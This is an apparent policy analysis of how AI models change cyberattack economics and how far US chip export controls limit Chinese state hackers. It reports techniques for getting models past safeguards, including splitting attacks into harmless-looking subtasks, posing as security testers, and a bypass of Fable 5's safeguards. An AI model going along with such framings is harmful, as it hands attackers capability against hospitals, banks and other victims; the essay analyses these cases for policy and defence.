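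The PHP installation figures come from IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, which tracked the versions that tens of thousands of websites reported each day. They are minimums because some suppliers install a fix without changing the version number. Even so, the gap between hosting companies and cloud servers is very large. A hosting company can update thousands of customers at once, while a cloud server may go unpatched because its owner has forgotten about it.

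After the first two weeks, the owners of cloud servers would have another 16 weeks before the lead ended, but they would probably use them poorly. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* cites figures from the security company Censys showing that 9.9 million services had moved to a safe version five days after the PHP fix, about 2 million a day on average, but only 346,000 had done so in the last 24 hours. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the exposed servers were still vulnerable after four weeks. Of the 43 million services that revealed their version, about 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the maintainers published at most source code. To be safe, their owners often have to move to a newer version and may have to rewrite parts of their websites.

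Public figures for industrial equipment are scarce, but IPinfo followed one case. In October attackers tampered with the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets. Within about a month, the number of Danfoss refrigeration control panels in France that were reachable over the public internet fell from 1,324 to 131. The owners had disconnected them rather than updating them. When researchers published six new flaws in the controllers in November, the number of exposed panels hardly changed. More supermarkets might have used a head start if they had believed the danger was real before the attack.

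The actual PHP flaws also show that a lead only helps defenders with the flaws they find early in it. Calif reported the flaws 126 days after the Mythos announcement, and the fix came out on day 197. A lead of 6.5 months would have left defenders one day to install it. The real lead in building exploits was shorter, because Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 three days after Calif's report. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found the PHP flaws by itself, but defenders couldn't have assumed it would fail.

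### Preventing harm or postponing it

A head start prevents harm if a vulnerable computer is fixed or replaced before the rival catches up. The managed PHP servers in the example would have been safe by then. A server running an unsupported version would have been just as vulnerable as before, so the lead would only have delayed the attack from April to October. That delay has some value, since the owner might replace the server in the meantime for other reasons.

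An extra month of lead from the controls helps with flaws that defenders find late and with owners who are slow to install fixes but eventually do. It makes no difference to a server whose owner installed the fix in June or never will. The controls may have added about two months to the lead. In roughly the two months before 2 November, Anthropic's count of fixed open-source flaws rose from 421 to 629. At that pace, two months allow about 200 more fixes, while 4,500 reported flaws are still waiting. These figures exclude the much larger number of flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software, which they can fix faster. McGuire's idea that each month secures another bank or hospital is right only for organisations that are fixing their flaws during that month.

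Defenders would get more done each month with more money and better organisation. Deadlines could also help. IPinfo noticed that system owners acted quickly when missing a deadline would break something. In October Google announced that its Chrome browser would soon stop trusting one of the certificates that prove a website is genuine. On 21 October, 88% of the university addresses IPinfo checked still depended on that certificate, and a week later 9% did. A government could set a similar deadline for fixing known flaws, at least for its own agencies and suppliers.

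But rushed patching can disrupt systems. The US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. Defenders also have many more patches to install. The main American database of software flaws added more than 17,000 a month in October and November, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025.

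Old systems that nobody will ever patch are the clearest case in which a head start postpones attacks rather than preventing them. One computer forensics expert said of PHP2Shell, "So many embedded installations out there that will never be patched." Owners can't rely on fixes for these systems, but they can protect them in other ways. Cloudflare gave even its non-paying customers filters that block the known attacks before they reach the server. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them at once. A supermarket can disconnect a refrigerator's control panel and send someone to adjust it, but a hospital may not be able to do the same with equipment that has to share patients' records.

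### The next model

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla fixed 61 security flaws in the browser in February and 76 in March, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos Preview, a newer model, then found another 271. One of the flaws Mozilla described had been there for 15 years and another for 20. Mozilla had also improved the way it used the models, so the new model wasn't the only reason for the increase, but the older one had clearly missed many flaws.

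As long as the American lead continues, defenders can therefore get a head start with each generation of models. When a Chinese laboratory matches Mythos Preview, American defenders may already have a better model, which finds flaws that the Chinese one would miss. If defenders have fixed the flaws Mythos Preview could find, the Chinese model will find much less to attack than Mythos Preview did.

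However, when the next model arrives, defenders may still be fixing the flaws the last one found. Firefox was in good shape by May, but the open-source projects Anthropic contacted had thousands of reports waiting in November. Faster AI progress may also shorten the lead, but people will still need time to write and test fixes. PHP's maintainers took 71 days even though the work was their top priority.

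Anthropic expects the challenge to return with later models but hopes that defenders will end up with a permanent advantage. That could happen if models checked nearly all new code before release and the supply of old flaws ran low. Mozilla plans to check each new change to Firefox, though it said in May that it hadn't yet found all the hidden flaws. Mozilla could also stop attacks by changing Firefox's design, without finding every flaw. One earlier change closed off a whole family of attacks, and Mozilla's engineers watched Mythos Preview try that route many times and fail. Such a change keeps working against later models unless one of them finds a way around it.

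### Who can use a few months?

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Soldiers have to learn to trust a new system, and it has to work with old equipment and keep working after an enemy cuts the internet connection. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, the side that deploys them faster can cancel out a three-month gap.

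Anthropic claims that a government can put a new AI capability into the field in "weeks, not years". It wants stricter controls, so it has a reason to make every month sound important. The Cipher Brief's opposing view is probably closer to the truth for drones and targeting. Hacking is different because the attacker needs little besides computers, and Chinese state hackers were already using Claude in 2025. The objection that adoption is slow applies better to defenders. A bank or a power company has to test every change to systems that must not fail, so it may take years to adopt a capability that an attacker can use in days.

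ChinaTalk doubts that a first mover's edge in software lasts long. It expects opponents to turn to separate internets, hardwired communications and local networks with no outside connection. If they do, a lead would quickly lose value for anyone who wants to use Mythos Preview as a weapon. Defenders would lose less, because a fixed flaw usually stays fixed after the other side catches up. The measures ChinaTalk lists are also defensive, and a head start gives defenders time to put them in place.

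The leading country can also use its head start to attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The American government could do the same to China. One Chinese analyst compared Mythos Preview to an automatic gun facing people who were still sharpening their swords. The Chinese government therefore has reason to see an American head start as a threat, even if the American government calls it defensive.

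To some extent, Washington has to choose between fixing software flaws and exploiting them. Chinese companies also run PHP and Linux, so every published fix protects them too. A spy agency that wants to exploit a flaw has to keep it from the maintainers, which leaves American users exposed to anyone else who finds it. The public figures show how many flaws Anthropic has reported, but not whether any government is keeping others for itself. Anthropic says reporting is slow because there are too few people to check the findings. It still has a list of nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it hasn't reported, and a Chinese agency that stole the list wouldn't need its own model to find them.

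## Are a million AI hackers more dangerous than a thousand?

Patel's second line of argument starts where the head start ends. Once China has a model that can build exploits, he told Huang, a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand, and the number depends on the compute available to run them. A short formula gives that number:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip × share of time in use ÷ tokens per second per agent

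This estimate counts only the tokens a model writes, not those it reads. Suppose Beijing gave its hackers 1% of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents, or 46,000, and ran them constantly. If each chip writes 1,000 tokens per second and each agent needs 50, one chip runs 20 agents and all 46,000 chips run 920,000. If each chip writes only 100 tokens per second, the total is 92,000 agents. These speeds are illustrative, and the tenfold difference between them affects the total more than any plausible error in the count of China's chips.

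### What chips manage in practice

Some published speeds exceed 1,000 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, when about 1,800 of Nvidia's H800 chips generated 168 billion tokens, or about 1,070 per second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), so each chip was serving about 50 conversations at once. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports nearly 2,800 tokens per second per H100 in a test with short prompts.

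Agents are much harder to serve than chatbots because the model has to process their history again and again. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. The median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 tokens of output. A chip can avoid processing the whole input again by keeping its earlier calculations in memory, but that leaves room for fewer agents.

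Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that directly measures how many agents a system can run, by replaying coding sessions and adding agents until they become too slow. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips in a rack, runs 57.5 agents per chip using V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second per agent, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. Nvidia wants customers to buy the newer chip, and its engineers tuned the GB300 system. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that better tuning could improve the H200's result.

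| Basis for the speed | Agents per H100-equivalent | Agents on 46,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration, 100 tokens per second per chip | 2 | 92,000 |
| Illustration, 1,000 tokens per second per chip | 20 | 920,000 |
| DeepSeek's chat service, 2025 | 51 | 2.3 million conversations |
| Coding agents on H200s | 1.4 | 64,000 |
| Coding agents on GB300s | 23 | 1.06 million |

(The last row counts each GB300 chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents.)

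The two measured results for agents differ by a factor of about 16 for the same model and the same number of H100-equivalents, so the type of chip matters a great deal. If GB300s made up a fifth of the 46,000 H100-equivalents and H200s the rest, they would run about 260,000 agents, four fifths of them on the GB300s. Keeping Blackwell chips such as the GB300 out of rented data centres therefore looks much more important for limiting the number of Chinese agents than the chips' share of China's compute suggests.

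American companies own many more Blackwells, so the US advantage in agents could be greater than the four or six to one implied by memory speed and processing power. Huawei links hundreds of chips into one system, which might serve agents better than separate H200s do, but the test didn't include Huawei's chips.

The size of the model also matters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and it is hard to run for agents on chips of the H100's generation. A Chinese copy of Mythos would be expensive to run on most of China's chips. But GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, has 744 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5.2 and fewer than half as many as V4 Pro. The figures for V4 Pro are therefore probably not too high for GLM-5.3, the most relevant Chinese model here.

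An operator can also run more agents on the same chips by making each one slower, so a count of agents means little without their speed. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, and the chip served about 300 times fewer users.

### Is China past the threshold?

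Huang said that China had already reached the threshold for what Patel feared, "and beyond". For a thousand agents, he is clearly right. At 1.4 agents per chip, they need about 715 H200s. A Chinese company could rent that many in one data centre and stay below the November rental rule's threshold of 758. With 222 B300s, just below the rule's threshold for that chip, it could run nearly 13,000 agents if the B300s performed as well as the GB300s did in the test.

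Running a million AI hackers is harder than running a thousand. It would take about 714,000 H200s, or 15% of China's compute. With GB300s it would take about 17,000 chips, or less than 1% of China's compute, but China would need to have that many free for hacking.

No export control under discussion would leave China with only enough chips for a thousand agents, so the realistic choice is between numbers much closer together. If the controls raised the ratio of chips in use from four to six, they cut China's compute by about a third, and 1% of the remainder can run 64,000 agents on H200s instead of 96,000.

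That doesn't prove Huang's claim that the concern is out of date. Passing a threshold would make it out of date only if agents beyond that threshold added almost nothing. Patel replied that any additional compute helps, but whether it helps with hacking depends on what the additional agents do.

### One target or many

Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular network and that every attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

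1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each agent makes one attempt with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets in is about 10% with ten agents, 63% with 100, and over 99.99% with 1,000. A second thousand agents would add almost nothing. If China wanted to get into one particular power company, Huang's threshold would exist and would be low.

More attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten. If those rates are right, K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and a model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two. That difference would matter little to an attacker with thousands of agents.

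But attempts by copies of the same model are not really independent. The programmer antirez argues that repeated runs eventually exhaust the paths a model can find, after which more copies don't help and only a more intelligent model finds anything new. His example is an old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Finding it requires working out how a missing check, a number that overflows and a supposedly impossible branch in the code combine. The weaker models he tried sometimes identified one piece of the problem but never connected the pieces. Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench is consistent with his view, because the model never achieved full control through any of the 41 flaws.

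When agents attack many different targets, the number of break-ins grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent attacks a different network and has a 1% chance of success, a thousand agents break into about ten networks and a million break into about 10,000. The returns from adding agents fall only when the attacker runs out of networks worth attacking.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly an agent works. An attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, including everything the model rereads. If a hacking agent reads and writes in the same proportions as the coding agents in Quilici and colleagues' recordings, it writes fewer than half a million of those tokens. At 30 tokens per second, that takes between four and five hours, so an agent could make about five attempts a day. The United States has several thousand hospitals and several thousand banks.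 If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of getting into each of 10,000 such networks needs about 230 attempts per network.

| Number of agents | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 months |
| 64,000 | 1 week |
| 260,000 | 2 days |
| 1 million | 11 hours |

On these assumptions, a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, because defenders can do far more in 15 months than in 11 hours. The controls have a much smaller effect, since cutting the number of agents from 96,000 to 64,000 lengthens the same campaign only from about five days to a week.

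The number of agents matters most for attacks that need separate work on each victim. When many computers have the same flaw, one agent can write an exploit and an ordinary script can try it on all of them. Sending as many attempts as hit PHP servers in October takes almost no AI compute. Agents are more useful once an attacker is inside a network, because every network is laid out differently.

### More compute for each attempt

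An attacker with spare chips can also let each agent work for longer. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the testers doubled the tokens available. Older models stopped improving early, but models from November 2025 onwards kept improving with 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

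AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of just over five percentage points per doubling of tokens. If a Chinese agency had a sixth of an American agency's compute and made the same number of attempts, each attempt would get a sixth of the tokens. At that rate, its success rate would be about 14 points lower, which is a real disadvantage but a much smaller one than the six-to-one compute ratio might suggest.

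With more tokens, agents can also complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete tasks that take a person about two hours 80% of the time, and that raising the limit to 50 million extends this to 14-hour tasks. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. A shortage of chips would therefore limit an attacker's long operations first, and these probably include the ones a government cares about most.

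*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which using more tokens stops improving a model's results. It counted a model as still improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which levelled off at a low score, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it, and Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high score but on average did not complete every step.

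The same researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. The ten runs scored only three points higher on a mathematics test and one coding test, and six points higher on another coding test. Newer models gained less from splitting the work. The comparison didn't include hacking, but if the result carries over, an attacker with a fixed supply of compute gains little by splitting it among a hundred agents instead of ten against the same target.

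Longer runs also waste compute beyond a certain point. AISI found that the compute used per success falls as the limit rises, then increases again because agents continue down paths that can't work. Gains are largest where an agent can test its own work, for example by running an exploit on its own copy of the target. They may be smaller when feedback is slow or misleading, and a real network gives an intruder much less feedback than a test does.

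### What chips don't supply

In The Last Ones, the testers give the attacker a way into the network. On a real network, attackers have to find their own, and extra chips don't guarantee that they will. More compute can help, because agents can write convincing emails or search for exposed servers, but it can't connect a model to a control system that has no link to the outside.

Knowledge of the target also helps a great deal. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks where they had to break into three machines in order. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 11% to 15% of runs with little information about the task and 41% with detailed information. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 8–12% to 36%. In AISI's example, using 25 times as many tokens produced a gain of about the same size. Spies, insiders and earlier break-ins can supply such information, so an agency with these sources may do better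 with a few thousand agents than a newcomer does with many more.

Extra agents can make an attacker easier to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of raising an alarm that makes the defenders shut the attacker out. The attacker then succeeds before being caught only one time in six, however many attempts it is prepared to make. Adding agents brings the outcome sooner but doesn't improve the attacker's odds. Real defenders may notice fewer than 5% of attempts. When AISI tested agents on a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their actions.

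Agents can choose their own next step on a network, but officials must decide which countries and companies to attack and how much retaliation to risk. They may also want to approve any attack that could shut down a hospital. A government can't use a million agents at full speed if officials have to approve each serious attack, but without that approval it may start a crisis it didn't intend.

Using stolen data involves a similar bottleneck. More chips help up to a point, because agents can translate and sort millions of documents. But somebody still has to act on what the documents contain, and a stolen aircraft design is of little use without a factory that can build the aircraft. ChinaTalk adds that hacking has limits as a weapon, and that even a much later version of Mythos couldn't keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

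### What else the chips could be doing

The calculation for 46,000 H100-equivalents makes a large force of AI hackers look easy to field because 1% sounds like a small share. The best objection is that most of China's chips aren't available. That allocation would be a fifth of the 237,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated in April for all of China's inference. If inference use has since grown as fast as estimates of China's total compute, the share would now be about an eighth.

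The same estimate allocates 50,000 H100-equivalents to business customers who build Chinese models into their own software, and 45,000 to a mixed group that includes government surveillance, military-related work and industry. Its author trusts the second figure least, because military use leaves almost no public trace. But the figure suggests that a permanent force using 46,000 H100-equivalents would roughly double what the Chinese state and its military contractors now use. Taking the chips from training instead would remove more than a third of the 128,000 that ChinaTalk allocates to training.

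Idle chips are a partial answer, since ChinaTalk assumes that inference chips sit idle 45% of the time, partly because demand drops at night. But Chinese companies already use some of this time for other work. On the day DeepSeek described, it used 278 servers to answer users at the busiest time and 227 on average, and at night it switched the spare servers to research and training.

China's other uses for its chips would constrain a long hacking campaign more than a short one. In a crisis, Beijing could order companies to hand over chips for a few weeks, and their customers would put up with slower service. A permanent force of AI hackers would be harder to sustain, because China's leading laboratories already limit customers' use to save compute. It would also slow the research needed to build the hackers' next model.

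The controls therefore force China to give up more customers and research for each AI hacker it runs, but they don't cap the number of hackers. Beijing can replace everything the controls took away by raising the share of its compute used for hacking from 1% to 1.5%. A government will probably accept those losses to attack its most important targets but hesitate to accept them for thousands of minor ones.

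### Compute for defence

American defenders can run agents too, and they have more chips to run them on. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that if models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, a system's owners can secure it only by spending more on searching it than attackers will. He compares this to cryptocurrencies, where the computers that do the most calculation win the most rewards.

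Breunig estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones by Mythos Preview costs $12,500. That seems far too high, because it implies a price of $125 per million tokens, and most of an agent's tokens are old text that it rereads cheaply. The same 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A lower price helps both sides and doesn't weaken his argument.

antirez replies that better models, and earlier access to them, will count for more than the number of chips. The two views are easier to compare with an example. Suppose a program contains a flaw that each search has a 1% chance of finding, and that attackers and defenders use equally good models.

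| Searches by attackers | Searches by defenders | Chance that only the attackers find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 100 | 23% |
| 100 | 600 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost zero |

A sixfold advantage makes a very large difference when attackers run 100 searches, but not much when they run ten. Once both sides run at least 1,000 searches, both find the flaw, and the ratio affects only who finds it first. Breunig is therefore right about flaws that are difficult but possible for current models to find. But antirez is right about flaws that only the defenders' model can find, because no amount of Chinese compute would let the attackers' model find them.

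Defenders have some advantages that the table leaves out. They can search code before releasing it, and they don't have to hide. Breunig points out that companies relying on the same open-source software can share the cost of searching it, though attackers also have more reason to search software that many companies use. AISI found that every recent model it tried on its own systems discovered something worth fixing, so defenders don't need the best model to make progress.

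However, the American advantage in compute is harder to use than it looks from the national ratio. Most American chips serve paying customers or train models, as Chinese chips do, and a larger national total doesn't give a small hospital access to Google's data centres. Huang expects thousands of agents to guard each working agent. Somebody has to pay for those agents all year, while an attacker can choose one week and concentrate on the networks without them.

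Finding more bugs also doesn't fix them. Maintainers were already far behind with Anthropic's reports in November, and six times as many searches would only add to the backlog. Agents can help check reports and write fixes, as Mozilla's did, so more compute could shorten the wait for fixes if maintainers had the money and staff to use it. Until they do, anyone judging by the compute ratio will overestimate how much safer American software is.

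The ratio therefore matters most while both sides are searching the same code, or when defending agents are watching a network that attacking agents are trying to enter. American compute makes no difference to an unsupported PHP server that nobody watches or updates. The danger to that server depends on how many attackers have a good enough model and whether any of them choose to attack it. A six-to-one ratio does little to protect such servers if the smaller side has 64,000 agents, and cutting that number by a third would still leave more than enough to attack most of the servers worth attacking.

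## Can attackers get strong models without Chinese compute?

The figure of 64,000 agents is based on the assumption, which Patel also made, that Beijing's hackers run a Chinese model on China's own supply of chips. But hackers can also use an American model through a false or resold account, run a published model on a machine in almost any country, or steal the files of a model that its maker has kept private. In the best-documented case of Chinese state hackers using AI agents, they used Claude, running on Anthropic's compute.

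### The campaign that used Claude

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

The operators wrote software that split each attack into small technical tasks, which each looked harmless, and gave them to copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as exploiting a flaw or deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person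 spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At that rate, one operator could supervise more than 20 such attacks at once.

Critics doubted that the campaign was as advanced as this sounds. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and said the novelty was in the coordination and volume. Claude's output also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check it. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) concluded that 2025 was "not a breakout year" for AI-driven hacking. Outsiders can't easily check the 80–90% estimate, because Anthropic's report omits the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would help other companies identify the same attackers.

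Even if these doubts are justified, the assumption that attackers depend on Chinese compute doesn't hold. The group used one of the best models then available, so it didn't have to wait for a Chinese laboratory to catch up or use China's supply of chips to run its agents.

However, American companies can watch this route more closely than the others. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed. Newer models also have stronger safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes hacking requests to a weaker model, so a false account gives an attacker less than the model's full ability.

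Attackers can sometimes use models without opening an account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell AI hacking services and models with their safeguards disabled. Criminals also hijack companies' paid access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into a cloud service and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Hijacking works even if the attacker's country has no AI chips, because the model runs on compute the victim pays for.

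### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to selected defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

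The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the less capable models it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had a reason to minimise the problem because it wanted its products back on sale, and its tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. But if the results are right, the order shut off an American model while anyone could still download a Chinese one that could write the same code.

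The order lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models for testing.

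A rule about nationality only works if customers give their nationality honestly, which state hackers don't. The order did stop them while Anthropic had the models switched off, but it also stopped defenders. American organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. The order also raised the question of whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all, similar to the doubt about whether BIS has the power to regulate chip rentals. The restored safeguards didn't keep Chinese companies away from Fable 5 either. In September, US agencies named it among the models that Moonshot had used for distillation, according to CyberScoop.

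### Models that anyone can download

The day after the order, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 and published its weights. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* points out that users can run such models on their own hardware, out of reach of governments and the laboratories that made them. The developer can't see these users to ban them, and it can't recall the weights once they have been downloaded.

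The security expert Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that restrictions on the large companies' models could help for "a few months at best", because open models that people run themselves won't have those restrictions. That is close to Mythos Preview's lead of about four months over GLM-5.3 in building exploits.

By autumn 2026, many attackers were using Chinese models. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model of the operator's choice to hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. The FBI found that operators most often chose Chinese models, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards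 when users described an attack as a security test.

A Chinese-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October, mostly with DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity following a break-in at nine of them. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) cites a separate CrowdStrike figure of about 140 compromised targets, which includes cases where the company had only moderate confidence. Even nine is probably more than the "handful" in the Claude campaign, which had about a seventh as many targets.

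Vapor Panda probably needed very few chips. In one intrusion, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. If their requests resembled those of the coding agents that Quilici and colleagues recorded, one agent would need about two and a half days to generate the responses. Repeating that work for 200 targets in 11 days would take about 46 agents running at once, or 33 H200s at the measured rate of 1.4 agents per chip. This estimate leaves out the agents that carried out the plans, but even ten times as many chips would be less than half the threshold in the November rental rule.

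It was also cheap. At the prices AISI used for its simulated network, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have saved more by running models on its own machines, and that it may also have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models.

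Patel's assumption is therefore partly right about these attacks, since they relied heavily on Chinese models. If a chip shortage had delayed those models, the attackers might have had to use worse or more expensive ones. But the operation needed only a few dozen chips, so keeping another 100,000 out of China would have made no difference to it once DeepSeek had published the models.

### The autumn attacks

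On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining agent programs with cheap, efficient open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). These are two of the routes that don't require the attacker's country to own many chips.

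The attacks did not depend on the best hacking models either. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for internet-exposed systems, try weak passwords and abuse badly protected connections between programs. The NCSC saw no new flaws in these attacks, and a head start in finding zero-days does little to protect an organisation with weak passwords. The rise followed the release of free tools such as ARTEX, which may explain its timing better than any advance in the models.

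The increase in Japan was larger, but its cause is less clear. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it doesn't mention open models or resold access. A single attack can also add several reports to the total if it hits a provider and more than one customer reports it. One attack on a Japanese cloud provider disabled services for 495 customers. In The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, experts attribute the wave mainly to criminals using commercial AI models and say there is no evidence of direct state involvement. The Japanese figures are therefore weak evidence about Chinese state hackers and even weaker evidence about their compute.

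On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* says the warning covers AI-powered tools in general, so the FBI's evidence for the role of cheap Chinese models comes from its November alert. The newspaper also cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect Chinese-linked hackers of using ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

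Amazon's findings from October and early November include a campaign, recorded by its decoy servers, in which attackers stole the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon attributed the activity it saw, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China.

### Stealing a model's files

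China could steal a model that no laboratory has published, and would not need the compute to train it. The model's maker would also be unable to monitor how the thief used it. Many of Fable 5's safeguards are separate AI systems that check requests and answers, so someone who stole only the main model's files would not get those safeguards.

Chinese-linked hackers target the companies that hold such files. CrowdStrike (2026) says they were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, and describes AI capabilities as a main objective. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its announcement gives no example of a stolen leading model. Such a theft is plausible, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 don't show that one has happened.

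Stealing an American model would immediately end the US lead in that model. The thieves would still need chips to run it, and inference compute would matter more for a model as large as Mythos than it does for DeepSeek's small ones.

### Which routes need chips

Slowing one route to a strong model delays attackers less when other routes are open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses this for decisions about releasing models, and the same mathematics applies to chip controls. Suppose an agency has four independent routes to a model with a certain ability. Each route has a constant chance of succeeding every month and would take two years on average by itself. With all four open, the average wait is six months. If chip controls double the average time for the route of developing the model in China, the average wait rises by less than a month.

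Each route has drawbacks. A model used through a false account still has safeguards, an open model may be several months old, and an attempt to steal a model may fail. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips may also take longer to publish its next open model. Chip controls can therefore still delay Chinese hackers' access to stronger models, but by less than they delay Chinese laboratories.

Export controls have the clearest effect on an agency that wants to run tens of thousands of AI agents on its own machines. It needs the chips whether it trained the model, copied it or stole it. Rented chips could supply some of that computing power, but an operation of that size would have to get around the November rule's threshold. A group that needs only 30 chips can rent them in another country and stay well below the threshold.

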